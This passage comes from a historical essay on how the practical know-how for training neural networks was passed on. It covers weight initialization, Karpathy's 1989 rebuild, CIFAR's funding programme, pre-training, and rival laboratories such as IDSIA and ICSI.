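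Specialists had already found a way to calculate a good step size, though most users probably went on guessing. In the early 1990s, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter published *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, which showed how to measure the sharpest curvature in a large network with little computation.

The S-shaped curve of 1986 has a defect similar to that of raw pixels. Its outputs lie between 0 and 1, so every later layer receives only positive inputs. Le Cun and colleagues recommended a curve symmetrical about zero, f(x) = 1.7159 tanh(2x/3). The constants make f(1) = 1 and f(−1) = −1, so a signal of ordinary size comes out at roughly the size it went in. They also advised changing the weights after every example, whereas Rumelhart and his co-authors had first added up the corrections over the whole collection. If a collection of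 1,000 examples is ten copies of the same 100, adding up the corrections first takes ten times the computation for the same step, and a large collection of handwritten digits is nearly that repetitive.

Finally, a neuron with m inputs should start with random weights whose standard deviation is 1/√m.

### How one number can make a network look untrainable

A simplified layer of n neurons that add up their weighted inputs, with no squashing curve, shows why the last rule matters. Each output is a sum of n products, so if the weights are independent and average zero, the variance of the output is n × Var(w) times the variance of the input. Every layer multiplies the signal's variance by the same factor again.

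With n = 100 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the weights, each layer multiplies the signal's variance by 100 × 0.05² = 0.25. The variance falls to about a thousandth of its original value after five layers and about a millionth after ten. With a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 1/√100, the factor is exactly 1 and the signal keeps its size through any number of layers. At 0.2 the factor is 4, and the variance grows about a thousandfold in five layers. In a real network that would push the neurons onto the flat ends of their activation curves, where the gradient is almost zero. Errors travelling backwards through the network shrink or grow in much the same way.

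A researcher who happened to pick 0.05 for a ten-layer network would see its error barely fall. She might check her code, try more data, and conclude that deep networks can't learn, which would be reasonable if nobody had told her the rule.

Simard and colleagues actually used the figure of 0.05 in 2003, for every layer of their digit reader, without giving a reason. The neurons in its four layers have roughly 25, 125, 1,250 and 100 inputs, so by the same simplified calculation the variance falls in three layers, triples in the other, and ends at about 1.5% of its original value. Their network evidently worked anyway. But the same figure would have caused trouble in a deeper network with 100 inputs per neuron, and the article contains no warning about this.

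### A shorter list of tricks

By 2003 newcomers had so many tricks to choose from that Simard and colleagues complained of a "confusing plethora" of methods. The list of what they left out is as useful as their results. They tried momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Neither helped, so they dropped both. They also managed without tangent prop, which Simard had helped invent at Bell Labs. An outsider reading the literature of the 1990s could hardly have known that she could do without these methods.

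They cared most about having more data, so they generated it from existing digits. For every pixel of a digit, their program picks random horizontal and vertical shifts between −1 and 1. It blurs these shifts with a bell-shaped curve 4 pixels wide, so that neighbouring pixels move together, and then scales up the shifts. The result looks like the same digit written by a slightly unsteady hand. Too little blur turns the digit into noise, while too much moves the whole digit without changing its shape.

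The error rates on the MNIST digits show how much this was worth:

| Network | No distortion | Simple distortions (such as shifts and rotations) | Elastic distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, fully connected | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Simplified convolutional | not reported | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Distorting the training images cut the plain network's errors by more than half, a bigger improvement than switching to a convolutional network. With simple distortions, the new convolutional network also did slightly better than LeCun's more complicated one from 1998, which had an error rate of 0.8%. Simard and colleagues thought faster computers might be part of the reason, since speeds had increased about 30 times in eight years and computers could now make hundreds of passes through the data.

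They also simplified the programming. In a convolutional layer, neurons near the edge of the picture feed fewer neurons in the next layer than those in the middle do, which makes it awkward to loop over them and collect the errors for each. Every neuron in the next layer has the same number of inputs, so the team looped over those instead and passed each one's error back. This could make the layer 50% slower, but they thought the simpler code was well worth the slowdown.

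Perhaps their most valuable advice was about catching bugs. They warned that "incorrect implementations sometimes yield reasonable results", because learning tends to work around bugs. To check for them, they recommended changing each input and weight slightly, measuring how the output changed, and comparing this with the gradient from backpropagation. Collins's laser builders knew when they had failed, but a network with a bug may still read 97% of digits correctly, and the person who built it may never find out that it could have read 99%.

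### Guides for outsiders, 2010 to 2012

Geoffrey Hinton wrote *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010) to share what his Toronto group had learned by experience. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a two-layer network that learns patterns without labels, and researchers were then stacking them to pre-train deep networks one layer at a time. Hinton suggested random starting weights with a standard deviation of about 0.01. He also suggested checking a run in progress by comparing the typical change in a weight with the weight itself. The change should be about a thousandth of the weight, and if it is much bigger, the step size is too large. The researcher with the good eye in the hypothetical company laboratory may have been noticing something like this without being able to name it.

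In the same year Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, asked why ordinary deep networks did so badly without pre-training. Part of their answer extends the calculation above. To keep the signal steady on its way forward, a layer needs n_in × Var(w) = 1, where n_in is the number of inputs to each neuron. To keep the errors steady on their way back, it needs n_out × Var(w) = 1, where n_out is the number of neurons that each input feeds. Both can hold only if the two numbers are equal, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

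Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

At the time, researchers usually drew weights evenly from the range −1/√n to 1/√n. This looks like the rule from 1998, but numbers spread evenly between −a and a have a variance of a²/3, so each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by a third when it should multiply it by 1. The effect is too small to notice in a network with two layers, but after five layers the variance has fallen by a factor of 243.

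On a set of artificial pictures of simple shapes, the new rule cut the error of a deep tanh network from about 27% to about 16%. On MNIST it made almost no difference. In a harder version of the shapes test, with a fixed set of 100,000 training pictures, a five-layer network initialized with the new rule misclassified 50.47% of test pictures, compared with 59.47% for a support vector machine. Fleuret quotes these two figures in his lecture slides, *Parameter initialization*, and by then students were learning the rule in class.

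This came only in 2010, even though Le Cun and colleagues had published the right standard deviation in 1998. They had also explained what was wrong with the 1986 curve, which Glorot and Bengio now found unsuitable for deep networks too. Bengio had even written the 1998 article on document recognition with LeCun and Bottou. Publishing a rule evidently did not make people follow it, even people close to those who wrote it. Most networks at the time were shallow enough to train despite poor initial weights, so few users had reason to look the rule up.

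The second edition of *Tricks of the Trade*, published in 2012, included Bengio's *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*. Bengio advised readers to tune the step size before anything else and suggested 0.01 as a first guess. He also recommended trying random combinations of settings rather than working through a grid, because some settings hardly matter and a grid wastes runs on them. In the preface, Montavon and Müller admit that tricks may lack solid theoretical foundations, and they repeat Bengio's warning that his advice is a guideline for readers to test and challenge. By 2012, a newcomer could read about most of what the specialists did, but she still had to find out which parts applied to her own network.

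### What programs carried

Researchers also passed on their skill through software. Bottou and LeCun wrote a program called SN in 1988 for describing and training networks, and LeCun's group used it for its digit readers. SN later became Lush, which anyone could download free in the early 2000s. Users of these programs got working backpropagation without having to write or debug it.

Theano, which Bengio's laboratory in Montreal released around 2010, went further by working out the gradient from the user's formula for the error and producing fast code for either an ordinary processor or a graphics chip. The laboratory also published tutorials whose example networks used Glorot and Bengio's formula for the starting weights, so a student who copied an example started from sensible weights even if she had never heard of the problem.

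Alex Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet did something similar for convolutional networks on Nvidia's graphics chips. It contained his fast routines, which most neural network researchers would have found hard to write, and small text files listing the settings of networks he had already trained.

The original source code of AlexNet, by contrast, stayed private for over twelve years. The Computer History Museum in California and Google released it in March 2025, after about five years of discussions. By then many programs called AlexNet were in circulation, mostly reconstructed from the 2012 article. The article gives the step size, the momentum, the weight decay and the starting weights. The team did not follow the 1998 or 2010 rules for the starting weights, and used a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer. They also started the biases (constants added to a neuron's input) at 1 in several layers,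 which they said sped up the early stages of learning. A reader could copy these numbers and get a working network without understanding why they worked together.

A finished program records the settings its author kept, but very few of those he tried and gave up. Someone who visited the author could learn about the others.

### Rebuilding a 1989 network

In a March 2022 blog post, *Deep Neural Nets*, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, tested how complete the old literature was by trying to rebuild an early digit reader. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) had described the reader, a convolutional network with only 9,760 parameters. Karpathy was already an expert, so his attempt is better evidence of how complete the article was than of what a beginner could have done with it.

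Karpathy had to guess several details. As far as he could tell, the original pictures no longer existed, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size and used the same numbers of them, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The article does not give the pattern of connections between the first two layers, which followed "a scheme that will not be discussed here". It calls the squashing curve simply tanh, but he suspected it was a scaled version, like the one in *Efficient Backprop*.

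In Karpathy's copy of the article, the range of the starting weights read "2 4 / F", where F is the number of inputs to a neuron. A decimal point seemed to be missing, and he assumed that a square root sign was missing too, so he used 2.4/√F. He was probably wrong about the square root, because LeCun's group used 2.4/F again in their long 1998 article and explained why. A neuron's total input grows with √F if its inputs are independent, but with F if they are strongly correlated. The group assumed strong correlation, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Karpathy had changed the formula towards the rule that modern practitioners know, which made his starting weights five times larger than theirs for a neuron with 25 inputs.

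It hardly mattered, because Karpathy's network misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits (4.09%), while the original had misread 102 (5.00%). On the training digits his network did worse, with 45 mistakes against 10. The two networks were given different digits, so it would be rash to call either one better, but he came close with no help from the authors beyond their article. None of the laser builders Collins studied had succeeded with only an article to work from, though Karpathy had advantages they lacked, including a modern programming library and the working habits of an established profession.

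He then improved the network with modern methods while leaving its size almost unchanged. He first changed the measure of error, which eliminated mistakes on the training digits but left 87 on the test digits. A newer training rule that adapts the step for each weight reduced this to 72. Shifting the pictures by up to one pixel during a longer training run reduced it to 43. Then he switched off random neurons during training, a method called dropout, and replaced the squashing curve with a simpler function, which left 32 mistakes. He checked the test score after every change, so the final count may be slightly too low. The largest single drop came from shifting the pictures, and LeCun's group was already training on distorted digits by 1998. Most of the other methods were new research from the 2010s, so nobody in 1989 could have passed them on.

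Others could soon repeat the exercise without guessing. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turned Karpathy's post into notebooks that students can run step by step. In February 2026 Karpathy published microgpt, which trains a tiny language model in 200 lines of plain Python. The field's central method can now fit in a few pages of code, though that code shows little about how to run it on thousands of chips.

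### Computing power, data and know-how

A natural objection is that neural networks lacked computing power and data, and that know-how was a minor problem. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, told an audience of chip designers that the history of neural networks can't be separated from hardware. Karpathy similarly thought that if he had travelled back to 1989 with everything he knew, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

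A rough calculation supports them. LeCun's group trained the 1989 network for three days on a workstation. By Karpathy's count, they showed it digits 167,693 times, at about 64,000 multiplications each. AlexNet went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, at about 0.7 billion multiplications per picture each time. That is about 7 million times as much work, and it would have taken the 1989 workstation more than 50,000 years. If computers kept improving at the rate Simard and colleagues reported, a typical 2003 machine would still have needed about 150 years. No trick could have closed a gap that wide, so a lack of know-how probably wasn't what delayed AlexNet until about 2012.

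All the experiments with digits and random strings were small enough for the computers of their day, so they can't show what a larger task would have required. For tasks that did fit, know-how helped a lot. A tenfold gain like Schraudolph and Sejnowski's equalled waiting more than five years for faster machines. Karpathy compared know-how directly with data. Training his basic network on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many as before, cut its mistakes from 82 to 54. The modern methods alone had cut them from 82 to 32, and the two together cut them to 24.

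Computing power also affects how quickly people can acquire know-how. Karpathy's laptop trained the 1989 network in about 90 seconds. A researcher with one workstation in 1989 could have finished roughly 120 such runs in a year, and Karpathy could have done as many in three hours. Many of the old tricks helped people avoid wasting a run, and Simard and colleagues suspected that some existed only because computers were slow. As hardware improves, a newcomer can rediscover such tricks more quickly by trial and error.

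This applies only to networks that have become small by the standards of their time. AlexNet took five or six days to train on two graphics cards, longer than LeCun's digit reader had taken in 1989. People who train the largest networks their machines can handle still get few attempts, so they benefit most from the help of someone who has done it before.

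## The CIFAR programme and the laboratories that carried on, 2004 to 2012

In the early 2000s, students who wanted to learn from someone experienced with deep networks had few places to go. Geoffrey Hinton led a group at the University of Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun at New York University led smaller ones. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly taxpayer-funded charity, paid for these groups and some others to meet. CIFAR and the three professors give this programme much of the credit for the revival of neural networks. But other laboratories kept working on them without its money, and one, in Switzerland, was winning image recognition contests a year before AlexNet.

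### Hinton's fellowship and the 2004 proposal

CIFAR has no laboratories of its own. Its members stay at their home institutions, and each programme typically meets two or three times a year, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), the government department that helps to fund it. Hinton became a fellow in 1987, when he moved to Toronto from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Mr. Robot* (Onstad, 2018) reports that Hinton disliked American policy in Central America and the Pentagon's funding of AI research, and that CIFAR offered him academic freedom and a decent salary. Hinton told CIFAR that he came "partly" because of the fellowship. LeCun worked in Hinton's Toronto group before joining Bell Labs, so two of the three professors knew each other long before the later programme began.

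The fellowship ended in 1998, when Hinton went to London to found the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. He returned to Toronto in 2001. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists a $10,000 grant from CIFAR in 2003 to draft a proposal for a new programme. About 15 people, including biologists, engineers and computer scientists, then made their case in a Vancouver hotel to Mel Silverman, who recommended programmes to CIFAR. Silverman was a physician with no stake in the disputes within computer science. He noticed that the others went quiet when Hinton spoke.

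The proposal aimed to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways, rather than to save an endangered engineering skill. The programme was called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, and some of its workshops were about inhibitory neurons or how people perceive human motion. Neural network researchers had carried on their work within psychology and brain research in the 1970s, and thirty years later those subjects again brought in money that machine learning alone might not have.

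Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, names Bengio and David Fleet among those who proposed the programme with Hinton. Her list of early members also includes LeCun, Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey, Nando de Freitas, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung and Max Welling. She was writing for CIFAR twenty years later, and hindsight may have shaped the list a little. For instance, she includes Ruslan Salakhutdinov among the international researchers, although he was then a doctoral student in Toronto.

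### Where the money went

CIFAR gave the programme $2.5 million over five years, according to *‘Future leaders’* (Hemmadi, 2024). Hinton's own list of grants has the same figure for 2004, and another $2.5 million for a five-year renewal in 2009. The programme's current web page, CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, dates the renewal to 2008, probably because the decision came the year before the money. A figure of about $10 million over ten years, twice Hinton's total, also circulates. It may include CIFAR's own costs or money from after the next renewal in 2014, or it may be an overestimate from memory. The safer figure is $5 million over ten years, because Hinton directed the programme and recorded each award separately.

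CIFAR spent $500,000 a year on a network spread over several countries. Hinton alone received $121,000 a year from Canada's science and engineering research council from 2002, and $200,000 a year from a national research professorship scheme. Together, these were nearly two thirds as much as CIFAR spent each year on the whole network. Another grant provided almost $490,000 for computing equipment.

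The research council never stopped funding Hinton, whatever conference reviewers thought of neural networks. Its basic grant to him was $36,000 a year in 1987 and $61,750 in 1993, and it rose to $82,500 in 1996, in the early years of the winter, and to $121,000 in 2002. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody would fund neural networks. But Hinton was famous, and the council might have treated a young researcher with the same ideas very differently.

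Universities and research councils were already paying for salaries, students and computers, so CIFAR could spend its money on bringing people together. In 2007 an American company gave Hinton $50,000 to support one postdoctoral researcher for part of a year. At that price, CIFAR's annual budget would have paid for about ten such posts, which would hardly have changed the size of the field. The budget went much further when spent on travel. Hinton lists 17 CIFAR workshops and seven summer schools between 2004 and April 2012. Ten workshops took place in December, nine in Vancouver and one in Granada, when the NIPS conference was in the same area and many members would have been travelling there anyway.

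Some of what they exchanged was practical. In May 2011 the programme held a workshop in Toronto on using graphics chips for machine learning, about a year and a half before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. CIFAR money also helped pay students to label the photographs in CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories. Alex Krizhevsky tested his convolutional networks on it before he tried the much larger ImageNet collection.

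### Twenty-eight people in a windowless room

Hinton had helped organise summer schools on neural networks in 1986, 1988 and 1990, but he lists no more until 2005. That July, 28 CIFAR fellows and trainees from Canada, Israel, Finland, Scotland and the United States met at the University of Toronto (Bawagan, 2018, *CIFAR Summer School brings together the next generation of AI researchers*). Universities did not yet routinely teach deep networks, so students outside the few specialist groups would have struggled to find a course on them.

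Professors gave tutorials and students presented their research in the mornings, and some afternoons were for programming. Salakhutdinov told Hemmadi that they held "little hackathons" to see what the models could do. Graham Taylor, another Toronto student, had spent months on a problem when he saw a student from Bengio's laboratory show a working solution, which saved him from spending more months on it. The British laser builders whom Collins interviewed had often kept this kind of knowledge from their rivals.

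Sandusky describes the 28 as "competitively selected". Salakhutdinov remembers "Geoff Hinton's buddies coming together", which seems more accurate for the first year. Most of those present already belonged to a group that trained neural networks, so at least at first, the school did more to pass skills between groups than to bring in newcomers.

The programme also helped students become professors, who could then train students of their own. Hugo Larochelle, who had studied with Bengio, was about a year into a post at Sherbrooke when Taylor got his first post, at Guelph. Larochelle shared his successful federal grant application for Taylor to use as a model. Taylor might have won the grant without it, but a new professor without funding cannot take on many students.

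The groups remained small. Ilya Sutskever told Onstad that Hinton's laboratory had ten or so students, who felt like outsiders but also "like we had a rare insight". The unpopularity of neural networks helped Hinton recruit, because students who already believed in them had few other places to go and he could pick from the best. This works only while such students have a laboratory to join, and it would have done little to help a less well-known professor looking for his first student.

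### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets*, which gave these groups a new argument for deep networks. It described a way to train a network one layer at a time before training the whole. This was known as pre-training, a word companies now use for a different procedure, the long first stage of training a language model.

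The method starts with unlabelled pictures and one layer of weights between their pixels and a set of hidden neurons. Each weight wᵢⱼ connects pixel i to neuron j.

1. The program shows the network a digit. Neuron j switches on with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is the weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.
2. It runs the same weights in the other direction to rebuild a picture from the neurons that are on.
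3. It shows the rebuilt picture to the hidden neurons and works out their probabilities again.
4. It changes each weight by

Δwᵢⱼ = η(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for real digits − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for rebuilt digits)

Here ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ is the fraction of digits for which pixel i and neuron j are both on. If both are on for 60% of real digits but only 45% of rebuilt ones, the weight between them increases by 0.15η. The weights gradually stop changing as these fractions become the same for real and rebuilt digits. By then the hidden neurons usually respond to common features, such as short strokes.

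The program then freezes these weights, treats the pattern of hidden neurons as a new picture, and trains the next layer in the same way. After about three layers, the researcher adds ten output neurons, one for each digit, and trains the whole network with labels and ordinary backpropagation. The weights are already useful, so the corrections can be small, and the error signal doesn't have to travel through several layers of random weights.

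The same year, Hinton and Salakhutdinov reported in *Science* that one such network misread 1.2% of the MNIST digits. The best comparable error rates they knew of were 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.6% for a network that started from random weights. None of the three programs had built-in knowledge of which pixels were neighbours, and none trained on distorted digits.

This was progress, but the method was not exceptional at reading digits. Simard and colleagues had done better three years earlier with a plain two-layer network, just by distorting its training pictures. Pre-training was exciting because it seemed to remove the obstacle to depth in general, for sound and text as well as pictures. It could also learn from unlabelled data, which were plentiful. Hinton and his co-authors could also prove that, under certain conditions, adding another layer improves a lower bound on how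 well the network models its data. Experimenters didn't keep strictly to those conditions, but the proof was still welcome because reviewers in the field kept asking about convexity.

Bengio's group tried a variant almost at once, in which each layer learns to reproduce its own input. Without pre-training, their deep network misread 2.4% of the digits, while a shallow one misread 1.9%. Pre-training with their variant cut the deep network's error rate to 1.4%, and Hinton's method cut it to 1.2%. LeCun's group in New York published a related method at the same conference, NIPS, in December 2006. News had clearly travelled fast between the three cities, and members of the programme may well have heard of the work before they could read it, since the programme had held workshops on closely related methods in December 2005 and April 2006.

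### Better morale, and a meeting beside NIPS

Before 2006, a professor who believed in deep networks could mostly offer students an argument based on the brain, but now he had a recipe they could try in obvious ways. Hinton lists four invited lectures in 2006 and 13 in 2007, at places including Stanford, Berkeley and Google. His 2007 Google talk, *The Next Generation of Neural Networks*, had 402,000 views on YouTube by 2015. But he had already given 15 such lectures in 2002, in the middle of the neural network winter, and the main international AI conference gave him its research prize in 2005. Like LeCun's colleagues, Hinton's seem to have honoured him without adopting his method.

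In December 2007 the group held a workshop on deep learning beside the NIPS conference in Vancouver. Participants recall that the NIPS organisers had rejected their proposal for an official workshop, so they arranged their own with CIFAR's help. Hinton's list includes a talk that month at a "NIPS workshop" on deep belief nets, presumably this meeting. He also gave a two-hour tutorial at the conference itself that year, but a famous researcher's tutorial does little for his students, who need other researchers to read their papers and hire them. At the workshop, people could see how many others were working on deep learning. By 2009 Hinton was giving one of the main lectures at NIPS.

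### Doing without pre-training

Pre-training turned out to be mostly unnecessary for the networks that made deep learning famous. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio showed that deep networks did much better with properly scaled starting weights. In *On the importance of momentum and initialization in deep learning* (2013), Sutskever, James Martens, George Dahl and Hinton trained deep networks from random weights, using careful initial settings and momentum.

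With momentum, each step keeps a fraction μ of the one before:

v ← μv − η ∂E/∂w, then w ← w + v

If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow to 1/(1 − μ) times their normal size, which is 10 times for μ = 0.9 and 100 times for μ = 0.99. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the steps largely cancel. This helps when the error curves sharply in one direction and gently in another, because training oscillates less in the sharp direction and speeds up along the gentle one. Sutskever and his colleagues raised μ gradually, in some runs to 0.999. They started each neuron with only 15 nonzero incoming weights, so its total input stayed moderate however many neurons were in the layer below.

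They tested this on the same kind of network that Hinton and Salakhutdinov had pre-trained in 2006, which compresses a picture through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. With good starting weights, momentum did about as well as a much more complex method that had recently worked without pre-training. Training failed when the starting weights were bad, and even with good ones the results were markedly worse if momentum was missing or poorly tuned. They concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights had probably failed because the weights were badly chosen.

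These experiments measured how closely a network could fit its training data. Pre-training can still help a network do well on new examples when labels are scarce, so the 2013 article doesn't contradict the earlier results. But the AlexNet team had also trained their network without pre-training, though they said they expected it would have helped.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had described momentum in their 1986 article, and the rule for scaling random weights had been in print since 1998. Specialists therefore had both techniques during the winter but had not combined them and tested them on deep networks. Pre-training probably helped most by getting people to work on deep networks again. Their reason for thinking that deep networks needed pre-training was largely mistaken, but in the years it took to find this out, a few dozen people learned to train such networks.

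### IDSIA

IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano, Switzerland, had kept training neural networks through the winter with Swiss and European money. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group there specialised in recurrent networks, which feed some of their output back in as input and so can process speech or handwriting step by step. Training them is like training a very deep network with one layer for each step. If each step multiplies the error signal by 0.9, only about 0.00003 of it is left after 100 steps.

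Sepp Hochreiter, once Schmidhuber's student in Munich, had analysed this problem in 1991. In 1997 the two published a solution, long short-term memory (LSTM). Its central part is a memory cell that updates itself by addition:

new memory = old memory + gate × new information

A long short-term memory (LSTM) network multiplies its old memory by exactly 1 at each step, so an error signal can travel back through 100 steps without shrinking. A gate, which is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set, controls how much new information enters the memory. A later version added another gate that lets the cell discard old information. Alex Graves, who took his doctorate with Schmidhuber, used LSTM networks to win several handwriting recognition contests in 2009.

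The group then took up image recognition. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues reported a record error rate of 0.35% on MNIST with a plain network of up to five hidden layers, using no pre-training and no convolution. They wrote that all they needed was many layers, many neurons, many distorted digits and a graphics card to speed up training. Their activation function came from *Efficient Backprop*, and their distortions built on those of Simard and colleagues. The Lugano group thus benefited from what the Bell Labs group had published, though it also had years of practice with neural networks. This is some of the best evidence that codified knowledge can carry the skill between groups, at least when the readers are already specialists.

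In 2011 Cireşan's team moved to convolutional networks on graphics chips and entered contests. In the final of the traffic-sign contest mentioned earlier, their networks identified 99.46% of the signs, compared with 98.84% for human volunteers and 98.31% for an entry from LeCun's group in New York. So by the summer of 2011 at least two groups could build such networks well, and Cireşan's group, which scored higher, had no CIFAR money.

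The rival groups had ties to each other. The AlexNet team cited Cireşan's work and compared their design with his. Graves later moved to Toronto as a CIFAR junior fellow and wrote a paper on speech recognition there with Hinton and Abdel-rahman Mohamed in 2013.

### ICSI and NEC

Another part of the skill survived in speech recognition, at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley. From the late 1980s, Nelson Morgan and Hervé Bourlard worked on combining neural networks with the standard speech recognisers of the time. Those recognisers needed to know how likely a snippet of sound was if the speaker was saying a particular speech sound. A neural network gives the reverse, the probability of each speech sound given the snippet. The two are related by

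p(snippet | speech sound) ∝ P(speech sound | snippet) / P(speech sound)

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.5 to a sound that makes up 10% of speech and 0.2 to one that makes up 1%. Dividing each probability by the sound's share of speech gives 5 and 20, so the snippet fits the rarer sound better. The recogniser then combines these scores with how likely each sound is to follow another.

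ICSI's researchers built special computers to train these networks and went on using them through the winter. Their networks were wide but usually had only one hidden layer. When Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton tried deep networks on speech in 2009, they could use them in place of ICSI's shallow ones, because others had worked out nearly twenty years earlier how to connect a network to a speech recogniser. Hinton had lectured at ICSI in 1988, 1990 and 1993, so he would have known about this work.

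Twenty years of competent practice at ICSI had kept neural networks available, but most speech researchers did not adopt them on its example. Wider adoption began after the Toronto students' results and a workshop on deep learning for speech at NIPS in December 2009. Hinton's list of publications includes co-authors from Microsoft in 2010 and IBM in 2011.

Several Bell Labs veterans had gone to NEC. In 2008 two of their colleagues there, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, trained one convolutional network to do several language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech. Both had earlier worked on support vector machines, the rival method, so researchers could evidently switch to neural networks. It must have helped to have people like Léon Bottou in the same building.

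NEC also illustrates how little interest neural networks still attracted. Few companies had more experience with convolutional networks, but when a team from NEC and the University of Illinois won the first ImageNet contest in 2010, it used support vector machines and hand-designed features. NEC might have developed a system like AlexNet itself if the method's prospects had been obvious to the people closest to it.

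### The dispute over credit

In their 2015 *Nature* review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that researchers brought together by CIFAR had revived interest in deep feedforward networks (those without loops) around 2006. Sandusky also credits CIFAR's support with helping to change opinion, and CIFAR has described its contribution as "connective tissue".

Schmidhuber pointed out in the critique quoted earlier that the three scientists cited only their own laboratories for this revival, though others had trained deep networks for decades. Alexey Ivakhnenko was doing so in Ukraine in 1965, and Sven Behnke had built deep convolutional networks by 2003 with money from other sources. Schmidhuber also thought the review should have mentioned his own work from the early 1990s on a stack of recurrent networks, which he saw as close to pre-training. Each network in the stack learned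 to predict its own input and passed only what it failed to predict up to the next.

Much of his criticism is about who had an idea first, and he is often right about that, but being first is different from persuading other people. Ivakhnenko's work had been in print for forty years without causing a revival. The CIFAR groups published on the same problem at the same time, ran tutorials and workshops, and sent students to Microsoft, IBM and Google. They may well have had fewer original ideas than their review implies and still have done most of the persuading.

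Schmidhuber's group had also shown by 2011 that convolutional networks on graphics chips could beat every other method in some contests. This is evidence that the skill had survived outside the CIFAR circle too. It is consistent with the review's narrower claim about interest in 2006.

All the witnesses have something to gain. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun built their reputations on this work, and Schmidhuber wants more recognition for his. CIFAR depends on donors and governments, and in 2017 Ottawa gave it $125 million for a national AI strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also had an interest, having funded CIFAR for thirty years, but its evaluation was more cautious. It found that results were hard to attribute to CIFAR because other funders paid for most of the same projects and members often produced the results in their main jobs. The evaluation covers 2012 to 2016,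 but the same problem would have existed in 2004, when CIFAR's contribution was a small part of each member's income.

### What would have happened without CIFAR?

It is hard to name a skill that would have disappeared if CIFAR had turned Hinton down in 2004. He would still have been a professor in Toronto with a research chair, a grant and new computers. LeCun had already gone back to convolutional networks in 2002, and Bengio had been running his group in Montreal since the 1990s. IDSIA, ICSI and NEC would have carried on, as would Simard's group at Microsoft, which published a convolutional network running on a graphics chip in 2006.

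Pre-training would probably have appeared without the programme too. The learning rule in its first stage comes from a 2002 article by Hinton, published after his years at the Gatsby Unit. Teh finished his doctorate in 2003 and Osindero in 2004. Hinton, Osindero and Teh, who wrote the 2006 article, had therefore all been trained, and had most of what they needed, before the programme could have made much difference. The Gatsby Foundation had promised the London unit £10 million over ten years, several times what CIFAR spent on its programme, but it gets much less attention in accounts of the winter.

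The programme's effect on the training of successors is less clear. Seven summer schools of around 30 people would make about 200 places, but many students came back year after year, so considerably fewer individuals must have attended. In Hinton's own group, nine students finished doctorates between 1995 and 2004 and seven between 2005 and 2012, which is almost the same rate, but their subjects changed. Several of the earlier theses were about protein structure, Bayesian networks, Gaussian processes (a statistical method) or similar topics, while the later ones include *Learning deep generative models* and *Training Recurrent Neural Networks*. Even under Hinton, a student in the late 1990s might not have learned to train a deep network. CIFAR's meetings probably helped to bring students back to neural networks, though the success of pre-training would have drawn some of them back anyway.

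People could also enter the field through its publications. Kyunghyun Cho, an isolated enthusiast in Finland in the early 2010s, told Hemmadi that he knew the Canadian groups from their papers before he met them. He joined Bengio's laboratory only in 2014. Without the summer school, more people would have been in his position, and some of them might have given up.

CIFAR probably helped neural network research most by helping it win acceptance. Scattered groups with different vocabularies are easy to ignore, and Olazaran thought this had happened to the neural network researchers of the 1970s. CIFAR's regular meetings gave the three main groups a common name for their subject and a common set of problems, and showed new students that they would have colleagues. The history of ICSI suggests that a good method can go unaccepted for a long time without such a community.

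Most of the computer vision researchers who switched to neural networks after 2012 did so because of a contest result, and someone else could have produced one. ImageNet was public and graphics cards were cheap. Cireşan's networks were the obvious candidates, but they would have needed a lot more work. He trained them on about 39,000 images of traffic signs, each 48 pixels square. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images and took them in at 224 pixels square, about 22 times as many pixels each. Krizhevsky's unusual programming skill may have saved a year, but LeCun's colleagues in New York could also have done this work.

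A reasonable guess is that without CIFAR's programme, the breakthrough in image recognition would have come one or two years later, and general acceptance perhaps three. The delay could have been shorter, because Krizhevsky and Sutskever might have joined Hinton's laboratory anyway. It could also have been longer if the early meetings kept Bengio's or LeCun's students from moving to more fashionable subjects, which nobody can now check. Losing the ordinary salaries and research grants would have done far more damage. CIFAR could revive the subject with $500,000 a year because others were already paying its members to work on it.

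## From a few dozen specialists to a large profession after 2009

Companies working on speech recognition were the first to want people who could train deep networks. Abdel-rahman Mohamed, a Toronto student, had heard Hinton lecture on deep networks and wanted to try them on speech, but ordinary computers were too slow. He and Hinton brought in George Dahl, who had worked out how to train networks efficiently on graphics cards, according to the University of Toronto's *Leading breakthroughs in speech recognition software at Microsoft, Google, IBM*.

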